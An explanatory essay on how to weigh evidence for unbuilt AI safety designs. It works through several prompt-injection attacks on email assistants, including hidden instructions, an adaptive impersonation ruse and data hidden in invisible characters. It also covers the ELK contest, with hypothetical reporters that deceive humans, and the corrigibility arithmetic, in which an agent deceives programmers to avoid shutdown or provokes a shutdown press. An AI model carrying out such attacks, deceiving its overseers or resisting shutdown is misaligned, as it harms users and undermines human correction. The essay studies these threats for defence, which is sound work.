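# What evidence should count before trusting an unimplemented AI safety proposal

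## Safety designs on paper and the attacks they must survive

An architectural safety proposal is a plan for arranging the parts of an AI system so that the whole stays safe even when one part, usually the AI model, goes wrong. For example, a plan might have a second model check the first, or require a person's approval for certain actions. Researchers publish these plans as papers, forum posts and company documents, often long before anyone writes the software, and sometimes nobody ever does. Funders, engineers and regulators still have to decide how much to trust them.

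Most proposals describe the design's components and what passes between them. They usually also include a formalism, meaning the definitions, model and theorems used to state the guarantee, and illustrative scenarios, which are invented examples in which the design behaves as intended. An unimplemented proposal has no evidence beyond this, because nobody has built a working version and attacked it.

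### An assistant that reads strangers' mail

Suppose an author proposes an email assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant can send mail and reads everything in its owner's inbox, including messages from strangers. The author worries that a stranger could take control of the assistant by sending it a message, so he or she adds a gate, a second program that compares each outgoing message with what the owner asked for and blocks any that doesn't fit.

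The formalism is short. Write *u* for the owner's request, *s* for everything strangers have put in the inbox, Sent(*u*, *s*) for the set of messages that leave, and Allowed(*u*) for the set of messages that the request permits. The guarantee is

Sent(*u*, *s*) ⊆ Allowed(*u*), for every *u* and every *s*.

In other words, no mail goes out that the owner did not ask for, whatever strangers write. The theorem assumes that all outgoing mail passes through the gate and that the gate correctly judges whether a message belongs to Allowed(*u*). Given those assumptions, the proof takes one line. In the paper's example, the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message contains an order to forward last month's invoices. The assistant tries to obey, but the gate blocks the attempt because a summary requires no outgoing mail.

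Nothing in this is false, but it tells the reader very little about whether the assistant is safe. The theorem assumes that the gate works "correctly", and that is the whole difficulty. Comparing an email with a request requires understanding ordinary language, so the gate would probably be a language model too, and a stranger's words can reach it through the draft it checks. Nobody has measured how often the gate errs or knows how much wanted mail it would block, and an owner who loses enough wanted mail will switch it off. The author also chose the scenario, including an attack that the gate stops.

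### Who attacks whom

The order to forward the invoices is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads and meant to make it act against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a nearly identical case, in which a user asks an AI agent to answer the overnight email and a planted message leads it to look for bank statements and send them to the attacker. Criminals have started to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign, analysed by the security firm Barracuda, whose emails contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. Attackers hide such text with invisible styling or zero-width characters. In one of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to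 add a fake urgent task changing a supplier's payment details.

An attacker of this kind needs two things, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the system, such as an inbox open to anyone. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending mail. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2025) adds access to private data as a third condition for data theft. An email assistant needs all of these to do its job, and removing any one would remove most of the product. The invented author therefore had a good reason to put the gate at the exit. OpenAI's engineers found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people, and that filters on incoming text don't usually catch the well-developed ones.

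A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. It is a different attack from prompt injection, though Willison (2024) complained that people use the two terms interchangeably. Suppose the owner gets the model to write a blackmail letter by presenting it as a scene from a novel. The owner is now the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the owner is the victim. The gate does not help here, because the letter is exactly what the owner requested and so lies inside Allowed(*u*). An author who called this design "secure against misuse" without saying whose misuse would be promising something it cannot deliver even on paper.

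### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

Security researchers settle such questions with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses for machine-learning systems, treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a security claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If the email assistant's author says only that it is "safe", a critic can refute the claim by stealing the owner's password, or the author can dismiss every successful attack as a kind the design was never meant to stop.

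In one usable threat model for the email assistant, the attacker wants the assistant to send a message that the owner did not ask for. The attacker has read the published design and can send any number of emails, but cannot log in to the owner's account or alter the software. Carlini and colleagues hold critics to the threat model too. In their view, an attack from outside it may be important to know about but does not break the defense, because the author never claimed to resist it.

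How much the attacker can see matters a good deal. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one by someone with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one by someone with little or no knowledge of it, who may still be able to send it inputs. It calls everything in between gray-box. If anyone can download the parameters of the model an assistant runs on, a stranger can study a copy with white-box access to that part. A stranger who can only send emails and see what comes back has black-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores from those who see only its final output. Scores help because they show whether a failed attempt came close. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a design that survives white-box attackers also survives black-box ones,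 but the reverse does not hold.

The safest assumption is that an attacker knows the whole design, a principle that comes from military cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, which users can change easily, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designs leak, and replacing a whole design is much harder than replacing a key. The assumption is realistic for a safety proposal, since its author has usually published the design.

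Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace the secret easily and that an attacker who queries the system not be able to extract it. A random marker that shows the model where the stranger's text begins and ends could meet both conditions if the software generates a new one for each email. A fixed password in the assistant's standing instructions probably fails the second condition, because attackers can sometimes get language models to repeat their instructions.

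### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Suppose somebody builds the assistant and wants to know whether the gate works. The easiest check is a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defense. The tester collects several hundred known injections, most of them blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions and forward something, and counts how many get through. The gate might well stop them all.

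An adaptive attack is one designed or revised to defeat a particular defense. Suppose the attacker reads that the gate compares outgoing mail with the owner's request. The attacker looks for a request that permits a lot, such as "Reply to anything routine", then poses as a supplier's clerk who needs a delivery address confirmed and a copy of the last invoice attached for reference. The message contains no suspicious command and the reply looks routine, so the gate lets it pass and the attacker gets the invoice. If the gate does catch it, the attacker changes the wording and tries again. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defenses, though the original evaluations of most of them had found attack success rates near zero.

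In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest on almost exactly this example. They simulated an email assistant with a tool for sending mail, protected it with several defenses, and let 839 participants try to make it send a message that its user had not requested. The organisers told participants how the defenses worked but withheld a few details, including the assistant's standing instructions and the exact name of the sending tool. Participants could not see the assistant's output, but they learned after each submission which stages of the attack had succeeded. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defenses, blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks and reopened the contest, so both sides adapted as they would in real use.

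The contest's scoring also shows why an attack success rate should be reported with its definition. The rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, but studies define the goal differently. In this contest, an attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defense failed to flag it, and the assistant then called the sending tool with the right address and content. Counting every correct call to the tool, flagged or not, would give a higher rate for the same attacks.

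### One success, many failures

Ordinary software testing measures average performance. Let *L*(*s*) be 1 if the strangers' messages *s* cause an unwanted email and 0 if they do not. The average of *L* over the mail that normally arrives is the everyday failure rate, which a tester can estimate from a sample. But the guarantee is about the maximum of *L* over every *s* that the threat model allows, so a single *s* with *L*(*s*) = 1 refutes it, however rare those messages would be in normal use.

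Random sampling is a poor way to find a system's worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure. An attacker needs only one failure and searches for it deliberately, keeping whatever changes bring him closer.

Failed attacks are some evidence of safety. The developer Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to email a real assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and extract a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived and the secret never leaked. If those emails had been independent draws from one fixed pool of attacks, the result would put the success rate for that pool below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. That limit would not apply to attacks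 from outside the pool. Irarrázaval also reports that the assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers could not probe it over a long exchange, and that after about 500 emails it had noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Attacks on the same model succeeded far more often in another setting. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reports a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, and 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The 6,000 failures are therefore good evidence about this assistant under the rules it was given, but weak evidence about email assistants in general.

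Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure, because the bad event may not have happened yet. Herley's argument also applies to critics who say only that "somebody will break this eventually." That prediction has no deadline, so no number of years without a break could refute it. A critic who wants to be taken seriously should produce an attack, or at least give a date by which they expect one.

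The asymmetry applies only to claims that no attack succeeds. If the email author had promised only to stop most crude injections, one clever attack that succeeded would not have broken that promise. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters they defeated still have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. Some alignment proposals involve no outside attacker and instead address the worry that the AI model itself will look for gaps in its controls. The demanding standard suits that case too, because a capable model would search for gaps deliberately rather than find them by chance.

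### Four states of evidence

A design can have four different kinds of support, and authors and readers often mistake one for another. The weakest is argument, where the author explains why the gate should work and describes a scenario in which it does. A good argument can expose a bad design early, but it covers only the attacks somebody has thought of.

Designers may also prove that a design is secure within a model of possible attacks. Such a proof covers every attack the model describes, which no amount of testing can do, but it doesn't cover attacks outside the model. In the contest that chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, now used worldwide, a candidate cipher called DFC had a proof of security against certain forms of attack. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, cryptographers then applied attacks outside the proof's model to reduced versions of the cipher, and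 its designers conceded that "provable security is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability." Machine learning starts from a worse position. NIST finds that developers mostly adopt defenses for AI systems because they appear to work in practice, and that the underlying algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography.

When the authors have tested a working version themselves, their results provide evidence of how it behaves. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried to break it. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to switch their frame of mind completely once the design is finished and try to show that it fails. This is hard for people who have just spent a year on the design, and they may miss the same flaws when attacking it that they missed when designing it.

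Outsiders do not share the designers' blind spots, and they have a reason to break the design. A design has the strongest support of the four states if it survives adaptive attacks by skilled outsiders who fully understand how it works and are rewarded for breaking it. Survival counts for less when few people tried or the rules restricted them. Not every design goes through the four states in order. Irarrázaval's assistant faced 2,000 outsiders without a supporting proof, and a theorem can exist for a system that nobody has run. An unimplemented proposal, by definition, can be supported only by argument and proof.

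The first step in judging an unimplemented safety design is to write down its exact claim, look for a counterexample, and check what any proof covers. The record of comparable designs then gives starting odds that the design will work, which expert opinion may shift. The next step is to build a first version and attack it, although some designs cannot yet be fully tested. In every case, the last step is to use the available evidence to decide how far to trust the design and for what use.

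## Writing down the claim and looking for counterexamples

A reader can turn a proposal into a claim that could be false by writing down what the design protects, which attacker it faces, what has to be true for the protection to work, how much usefulness the owner may lose, and what evidence would show that it had failed. If the proposal omits one of these, the reader fills the gap with the most sensible guess and marks it as a guess.

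Usefulness is the easiest part of the claim to forget. An email assistant that never sends anything would meet the invented author's guarantee, unless the claim also states how much wanted mail must get through.

### A plan made before the mail is opened

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of arranging an AI agent so that hidden instructions can do less harm. The abstract claims "provable resistance to prompt injection", but the paper contains no theorem and reports no working version or attack test. Its arguments rest on the structure of each pattern and on ten case studies. Other teams have built systems along some of these lines, but the paper has to be judged on its arguments.

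The plan-then-execute pattern suits an email assistant. The assistant reads its owner's request and lists the tools it will use before opening any mail or calendar entry. Suppose the owner asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two steps: read today's calendar and send an email to John Doe's address. A stranger who has planted instructions in a calendar entry cannot add a third step, but he can change what the email says.

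To write this as a claim, let *u* be the owner's request and *s* everything strangers have written, as before. Let Plan(*u*) be the set of tools in the plan and Run(*u*, *s*) the set of tools the assistant actually uses. Then the pattern promises

Run(*u*, *s*) ⊆ Plan(*u*), for every *u* and every *s*.

In their email case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a stronger claim, that untrusted data cannot affect the choice or sequence of actions. One of their own sample requests makes this claim hard to defend. An owner asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a vacation, and the assistant has to work out who they are from recent emails and meetings. The number of emails it sends therefore depends on what is in the inbox, and someone who sends the owner enough meeting invitations might get onto the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recognize that the plan must allow for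 an unknown number of recipients, but with that allowance, only the weaker claim about tools is safe to make.

The attacker in this case study can send the owner emails and calendar invitations, including images and attachments. The case study excludes attacks by the owner, who gains nothing from tricking an assistant that has only the owner's own privileges. But an honest owner can paste text from a malicious website into a request, and the pattern doesn't protect against instructions in the request itself.

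The main assumption is that the agent finishes planning before it sees anything untrusted. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building plan-then-execute systems, requires the agent to plan in a trusted state and then keep the plan unchanged while it handles untrusted material. But *SPA* (2026) points out that the planner usually sees the names and descriptions of its tools, so an attacker who writes a malicious description can bias the plan without sending any email.

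Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness if the model can write a flexible enough plan. They expect a database assistant to lose more, because it can no longer look at its results and decide whether they answer the question. They give no figures for either, so a tester would have to set a threshold, such as requiring the protected assistant to complete 95% of the requests that an unprotected one completes.

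A single email that makes the assistant use a tool outside its plan would refute the claim. A false schedule sent to John Doe would not, and neither would some thefts. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to answer a stranger's email using information from the inbox, and the plan is to read the email, search the inbox and send a reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden instruction could make the assistant search for additional secrets and encode them in the reply with invisible characters. The attacker would get the secrets even though the assistant used only the tools in its plan. For this request, the pattern falls short of the paper's guiding principle that untrusted input must never be able to trigger a harmful action. The researchers recommend combining patterns for that sort of reason.

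Later designs have the same gap. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks an assistant's actions against a plan made by an isolated planner. The paper acknowledges that an attacker may still hijack details that depend on outside material, since the planner never sees that material. In a bank transfer, for example, the assistant could follow the planned steps exactly and still send the money to an account that the attacker supplied.

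*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows how exact a claim of this kind can be. It compares an assistant with a reference agent and counts a leak as a breach only if the reference agent could not have produced it. For a defined class of injections, it proves that permanently removing the tools an injection could misuse when the assistant first reads untrusted material is enough to prevent such breaches. It also lists what the guarantee excludes, including a planner the attacker can influence and a tool whose reply depends on how the assistant calls it. Engineers can compare that list with the system they intend to build.

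Case studies cannot replace such a statement, but they can reveal that a pattern has been misread. In one, an assistant that manages files commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could use both to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, so a short list of permitted tools may still allow serious harm. The case studies cannot show how often a model writes a workable plan, how many wanted tasks it fails to finish, or whether programmers will keep the plan separate from the mail. The authors chose all ten examples, so they don't show how often the patterns would fit real products.

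Readers can look for counterexamples to such a paper's claims without writing any software. For a programming assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a second model reduce outside documentation to a strict format, for example with method names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this if the format is strict enough. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggested the method name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which has 29 characters and spells out a command that deletes files. Willison did not test whether an agent would act on it, but the example shows that a length limit alone does not keep instructions out.

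### Builder and breaker

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), has made this sort of objection into a research method. A "builder" proposes an algorithm, and a "breaker" looks for a plausible story in which it fails. The builder then has to propose a new algorithm, unless they can show that the story contradicts itself, in which case the breaker needs a new story. One person can play both parts.

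*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the method to an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the forecast video would look perfect. But a predictor that forecasts that video correctly must somehow represent the tampering. The aim is to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

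The builder starts by proposing that people label cases they can easily understand and that the reporter learn from those labels. The builder hopes the reporter will then also answer honestly in harder cases.

The breaker then describes a world in which this fails. The predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, but their nets contain different variables. An honest reporter would translate what the predictor has worked out into terms the human understands. A dishonest one would calculate what a human would believe after watching the video and report that. Both reporters answer every easy case correctly, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If training produces the dishonest one, it will report that the diamond is safe whenever the trick would fool a person.

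Next, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, and trains the reporter on what the operator knows. The breaker replies that a reporter could imitate a more thorough human who checks for every trick an operator might think of. That reporter would pass the training but miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. So the builder brings in AI assistants to teach people the physics. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes for the sake of argument that methods for keeping such assistants honest, such as debate between AI systems, work as hoped. The breaker answers that ordinary training may find knowledge with far less computing than any process that has to explain it to people. This counts as a failure because the paper defines the permitted loss of usefulness in terms of computing, and a solution may need only slightly more of it than the unsafe system.

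A breaker's story can be unlikely, but it must be possible and free of contradictions, and the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also requires that the model understand the question and have the information that the answer is false. The story can leave out details, as mathematicians leave routine steps out of a proof, provided the breaker can fill them in if challenged.

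### A contest judged by counterexamples

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples found so far. Entrants did not have to solve the problem, only to propose a training strategy that survived every counterexample on the list, so that ARC had to invent a new one. Prizes started at $5,000, and ARC would pay $50,000 for a strategy it had not considered, if the strategy seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. The published list worked like a static test, and ARC's search for new counterexamples worked like an adaptive attack, except that both took place on paper.

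*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the judges considered 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and gave eight of those people a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest there were 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

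ARC grouped about 90% of the entries by the counterexample that broke them. The award often depended on how much extra the breaker had to assume.

| Proposed way to favor an honest reporter | Counterexample | Award for the best entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed and invents a world that fits the video | Honorable mention |
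| Reward answers that help a second AI system with some task | The reporter hides information for the second system in its choice of words | Honorable mention |
| Do the same, but restrict the wording and check answers for consistency | The reporter hides the information in facts that the video leaves open | Prize |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" changes everything | Prize |
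| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor starts to represent the world in a new way, and imitating a human is easier than learning to translate it | Prize |

The second and third rows show the method working well. The breaker found a simple trick, entrants blocked it, and the next trick needed what ARC called a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world. Entrants had narrowed the conditions under which their approach would fail, though they had not solved the problem.

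The judging was less exact than the table suggests. ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made mistakes. It also said that failing to win a prize did not reliably mean a proposal was poor. A prize showed that ARC's existing counterexamples did not defeat an idea, which is useful to know but is not evidence that the idea would work in a trained model.

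In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or an understanding of why the problem was hard. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later aim of estimating a model's chance of catastrophic failure from its internal structure, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests.

### An agent that accepts being switched off

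A counterexample is harder to dispute when the proposal is written as a formula. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the slightest sign of defection. A capable system would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

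Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined a version of this idea with a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The agent in their model maximises expected utility, which means that it gives every outcome a score and picks the action with the highest average score. They set five requirements for the scoring rule:

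1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause the press.
4. It leads the agent to build other agents only if those also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal task.

In the model, the agent acts, sees whether somebody has pressed the button, then acts again. *N* is the score from the normal task, and *S* is a score that rewards shutting down. The obvious rule is to use *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does.

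Simple arithmetic shows why it fails. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. The agent expects 6 points. If it can rule out the press by deceiving the programmers, and loses 1 point for doing so, it gets 9, so it deceives them. Now raise the reward for shutting down to 20. The agent expects 15 points if it behaves normally and 20 if it provokes a press, so it misbehaves to alarm the programmers. The paper proves that the agent always does better by preventing the press in this way if the shutdown reward is low enough, and by provoking it if the reward is high enough.

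Utility indifference adds a correction that balances the two cases. If *a* is the agent's first action, the rule becomes

*U* = *N*, if nobody presses the button,

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*), if somebody presses it,

where *f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

E is the average the agent expects, given what follows the bar. The correction adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on with its task and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. After a press, its average score is therefore E[*S* | press, *a*] + *f*(*a*), which equals E[*N* | no press, *a*], its average score if nobody presses. Since its average score doesn't depend on the chance of a press, the agent will not give up any of its task score to change that chance. The agent still shuts down when told to, because *f* depends only on an action it has already taken and cannot affect its next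 choice.

Soares and colleagues then looked for cases in which an agent following the formula would do something its makers did not want. They could have skipped this step and published the formula with only the theorem and a reassuring scenario, since it already looked like a solution.

Their counterexample is set on a building site. The agent is about to write the software for heavy machinery, and can include a feature that stops the machines when somebody presses the button. Leaving it out would save a little time and raise the expected task score from 100 to 101. After a press, the shutdown score would be −1,000 if the machines kept moving and 0 if they stopped. Without the feature, *f* is 101 + 1,000 = 1,101, so after a press the agent expects −1,000 + 1,101 = 101 points. With the feature it expects 100. The agent therefore leaves the feature out, and would do so however great the damage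 and however little time it saved. This means the rule fails the requirement about building other agents.

Another failure can occur with a coin flip. The agent gets 10 points for heads and none for tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[*N* | no press, *a*] is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after tails, so it expects 10 points however the coin lands. It therefore builds the arm, which breaks the rule against causing a press. If somebody else has already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it, and doing so would break the rule against preventing a press.

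An arm and a coin are harmless, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that cannot reach its own button. Such an agent might commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that the programmers will press the button for it.

"Corrigibility" suggests that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin failure. The machinery failure seems harder to fix, because compensating the agent for a button press is the central idea of the technique. The paper notes that Armstrong's own version avoids the machinery failure but makes the agent act as though it held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. It also describes a conflict in its own requirements. Any effort an agent spends on making its machines obey the button is taken from its normal task, and nobody had said how much it should spend. Demanding obedience "at all costs" would not help, because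 the agent might then waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises these failures into a proof that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward score of the usual kind can meet all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reviews attempts to avoid such failures by changing the setup. In one, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, the agent compares only histories of the same length, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown and run for longer.

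### What argument misses and what it wrongly rejects

Attacking a proposal by argument takes little money or effort. ARC's contest paid out about $1,400 per proposal, and Soares and colleagues needed only a ten-page paper. Argument also finds structural faults, which better programming would not remove. Any program that followed the indifference formula exactly would neglect the machinery, however well written it was. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and need no unusual theory of agents. In 2015, nobody could have tested the formula on an agent capable of outwitting its programmers, so argument was almost the only way to examine it.

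A breaker can only use failures that somebody has imagined. Programming mistakes and badly chosen settings arise when a proposal is implemented, so a story about its formula will not reveal them. Specialists can also look at a simple diagram for a long time without seeing what is wrong. This happened with an assistant made of two models, whose flaw emerged when others tried to build on it. Opening the search to outsiders helps somewhat. ARC reported that several contest entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to it, although most explored approaches it had already considered.

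Christiano and colleagues claim only that a strategy that survives the game "appears to work on paper" and is ready for people to start testing. That is sensible as long as readers don't mistake surviving the game for a test result.

The opposite complaint is that the method rejects good designs. A breaker wins with any possible counterexample, even a very unlikely one, and real neural networks may never behave as it requires. One of ARC's own verdicts supports this complaint. Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that a reporter could answer questions from it but could not work out what a human would believe. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that worked by simulating a human. ARC admitted that this might take too much computing to be feasible, and expected the best compressor in practice to translate honestly in some places, so the idea might still have been useful.

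Christiano and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a strategy may work for AI systems as capable as people but fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. They add that it would be strange for a method to work on a messy real system and fail on a simple one. The argument about time is persuasive when a failure would be catastrophic and a test would come too late. It is much weaker for an email assistant, whose owner can measure how often it fails and recover from most mistakes.

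For such cases, Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* offers a probabilistic version of the game. The builder may claim only that a design will probably work. If the breaker's story seems unlikely, the builder must state the assumption that makes it unlikely, and the breaker can then attack that assumption. For the compression idea, the builder might assume that simulating a human takes more computation than honest translation, an assumption researchers could investigate by experiment.

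A counterexample refutes a particular claim, but the design may still support a narrower one. The reply that leaks secrets in invisible characters refutes the claim that strangers cannot steal data through the assistant, but not the claim that they cannot make it use unplanned tools. An owner may still find that second guarantee worth having. An author who narrows a claim has to check it against the old counterexamples again. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. Without that rule, the arm that presses the button on tails no longer counts as a failure. The agent that removes an arm set to press it on heads still does, if the claim covers those circumstances, because it is preventing its own shutdown.

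## Checking what a mathematical proof covers

No counterexample can defeat a theorem that has a correct proof. A critic of a proved design has to find out where the theorem stops applying, and five questions usually locate the edge:

1. What exactly does the theorem state?
2. Which attackers does it cover?
3. What does it assume?
4. Does the running code match the model in the proof?
5. Does the guarantee survive when somebody joins the design to other parts?

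A weak point in the invented email gate example is the assumption that the gate judges every message correctly. There is also no code yet to compare with the model. Connecting the gate to other parts creates another problem.

Suppose an engineer builds the assistant and later gives it a calendar tool. When the assistant creates an event, the calendar service emails every guest an invitation that includes whatever the assistant wrote in the description. A stranger can ask for a meeting "with last month's invoices pasted into the notes", and the invoices leave without passing through the gate. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to this system, because it assumes that all outgoing mail passes through the gate and the calendar invitations do not.

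### Two proofs and a gap between them

Something similar happened to WPA2, the protocol that encrypts traffic on most home and office Wi-Fi networks. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the four-way handshake that a laptop and a router with a shared password use to agree on a fresh key for each connection. The router sends a random number. The laptop picks its own random number, calculates the key from both numbers and the shared secret, and sends its number back. The router calculates the same key and sends a third message telling the laptop it can start using the key. The laptop installs the key and sends a fourth message to confirm.

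Deriving a key and installing it are separate events. A laptop that has derived the key knows it, but can encrypt with it only after installing it. Installation also sets a packet counter to zero. For each packet, the laptop mixes the key with the current count to produce a string of bits called a keystream, then combines that with the message. If *P* is the message, *K* the keystream and ⊕ the operation that compares two strings bit by bit, the encrypted packet is *C* = *P* ⊕ *K*. The count must never repeat under the same key. If it does, two packets share a keystream and

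*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂.

The keystream has dropped out, so an eavesdropper who can guess one of the messages can read the other.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, researchers at KU Leuven, found a way to make the count repeat. Their attacker sits between the laptop and the router and blocks the fourth message. When the router gets no reply, it sends its third message again, as the standard requires. The laptop then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero, so the next packets reuse old keystreams. The attacker can then decrypt traffic, and with some of the permitted ciphers can forge it, without learning the password or the key.

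Researchers had published proofs about this protocol, which the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs*, a post on Cryptography Engineering. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker alters and replays its messages. Other cryptographers had proved the encryption secure, provided that the count never repeats. Green thinks the 2005 proof is correct. Vanhoef (2017) writes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that "the combination" of the handshake and the encryption "was not proven secure", so the attack does not contradict either result.

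The 2005 proof left out key installation because it addressed whether an attacker could learn the key, and installing a key twice reveals nothing about it. The repeated count mattered only to the encryption proof, which assumed that the count would not repeat. Each team had a sensible reason to stop where it did, but apparently nobody checked that the handshake met the assumption on which the encryption proof relied. Green gives some reasons why: the number of cases grows exponentially as parts are added, the standard was hard for outsiders to obtain, and it contained no formal description of the handshake's states, only scattered pseudocode.

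Even so, a reader could have found the gap with pencil and paper. The encryption proof has one conspicuous condition, and a reader who noticed it would naturally ask what can reset the counter. A reviewer of an unimplemented AI proposal can do the same kind of check by listing every assumption in the proof alongside the component that is supposed to make it true. If an assumption has no such component, the reviewer should try to break it first.

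Products that implemented the same standard also behaved differently. Vanhoef reports that the attack on the four-way handshake didn't work against Windows and iOS, and Green adds that both rejected the repeated message. The program that Linux and Android 6 used installed an all-zero key when it received the repeated message, which was much worse than what the standard required. No one could have predicted either result from a proof about the written protocol.

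The repairs went wrong at first because nobody had proved they would work. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally for their countermeasures, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. A year later the two researchers found ways around both versions. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that included the handshake, the encryption, a power-saving mode and their interactions, and that let the attacker exploit a repeated count. Before proving anything, they removed the countermeasures and confirmed that the 2017 attack appeared in the model. They then proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret.

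Anyone with a formal model can run the same check by deleting the defense and seeing whether a known attack now succeeds. If it doesn't, the model is too coarse to show that the defense works. In the email example, deleting the gate would let the order to forward the invoices succeed. But an attack through the calendar would not appear with or without the gate, because the model has no calendar.

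### Where the bugs are in verified software

Formal verification closes part of the gap between model and code by proving theorems about the program itself. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) tested how much of the gap remained in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Their developers had proved that programs running on several machines would stay consistent with one another. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

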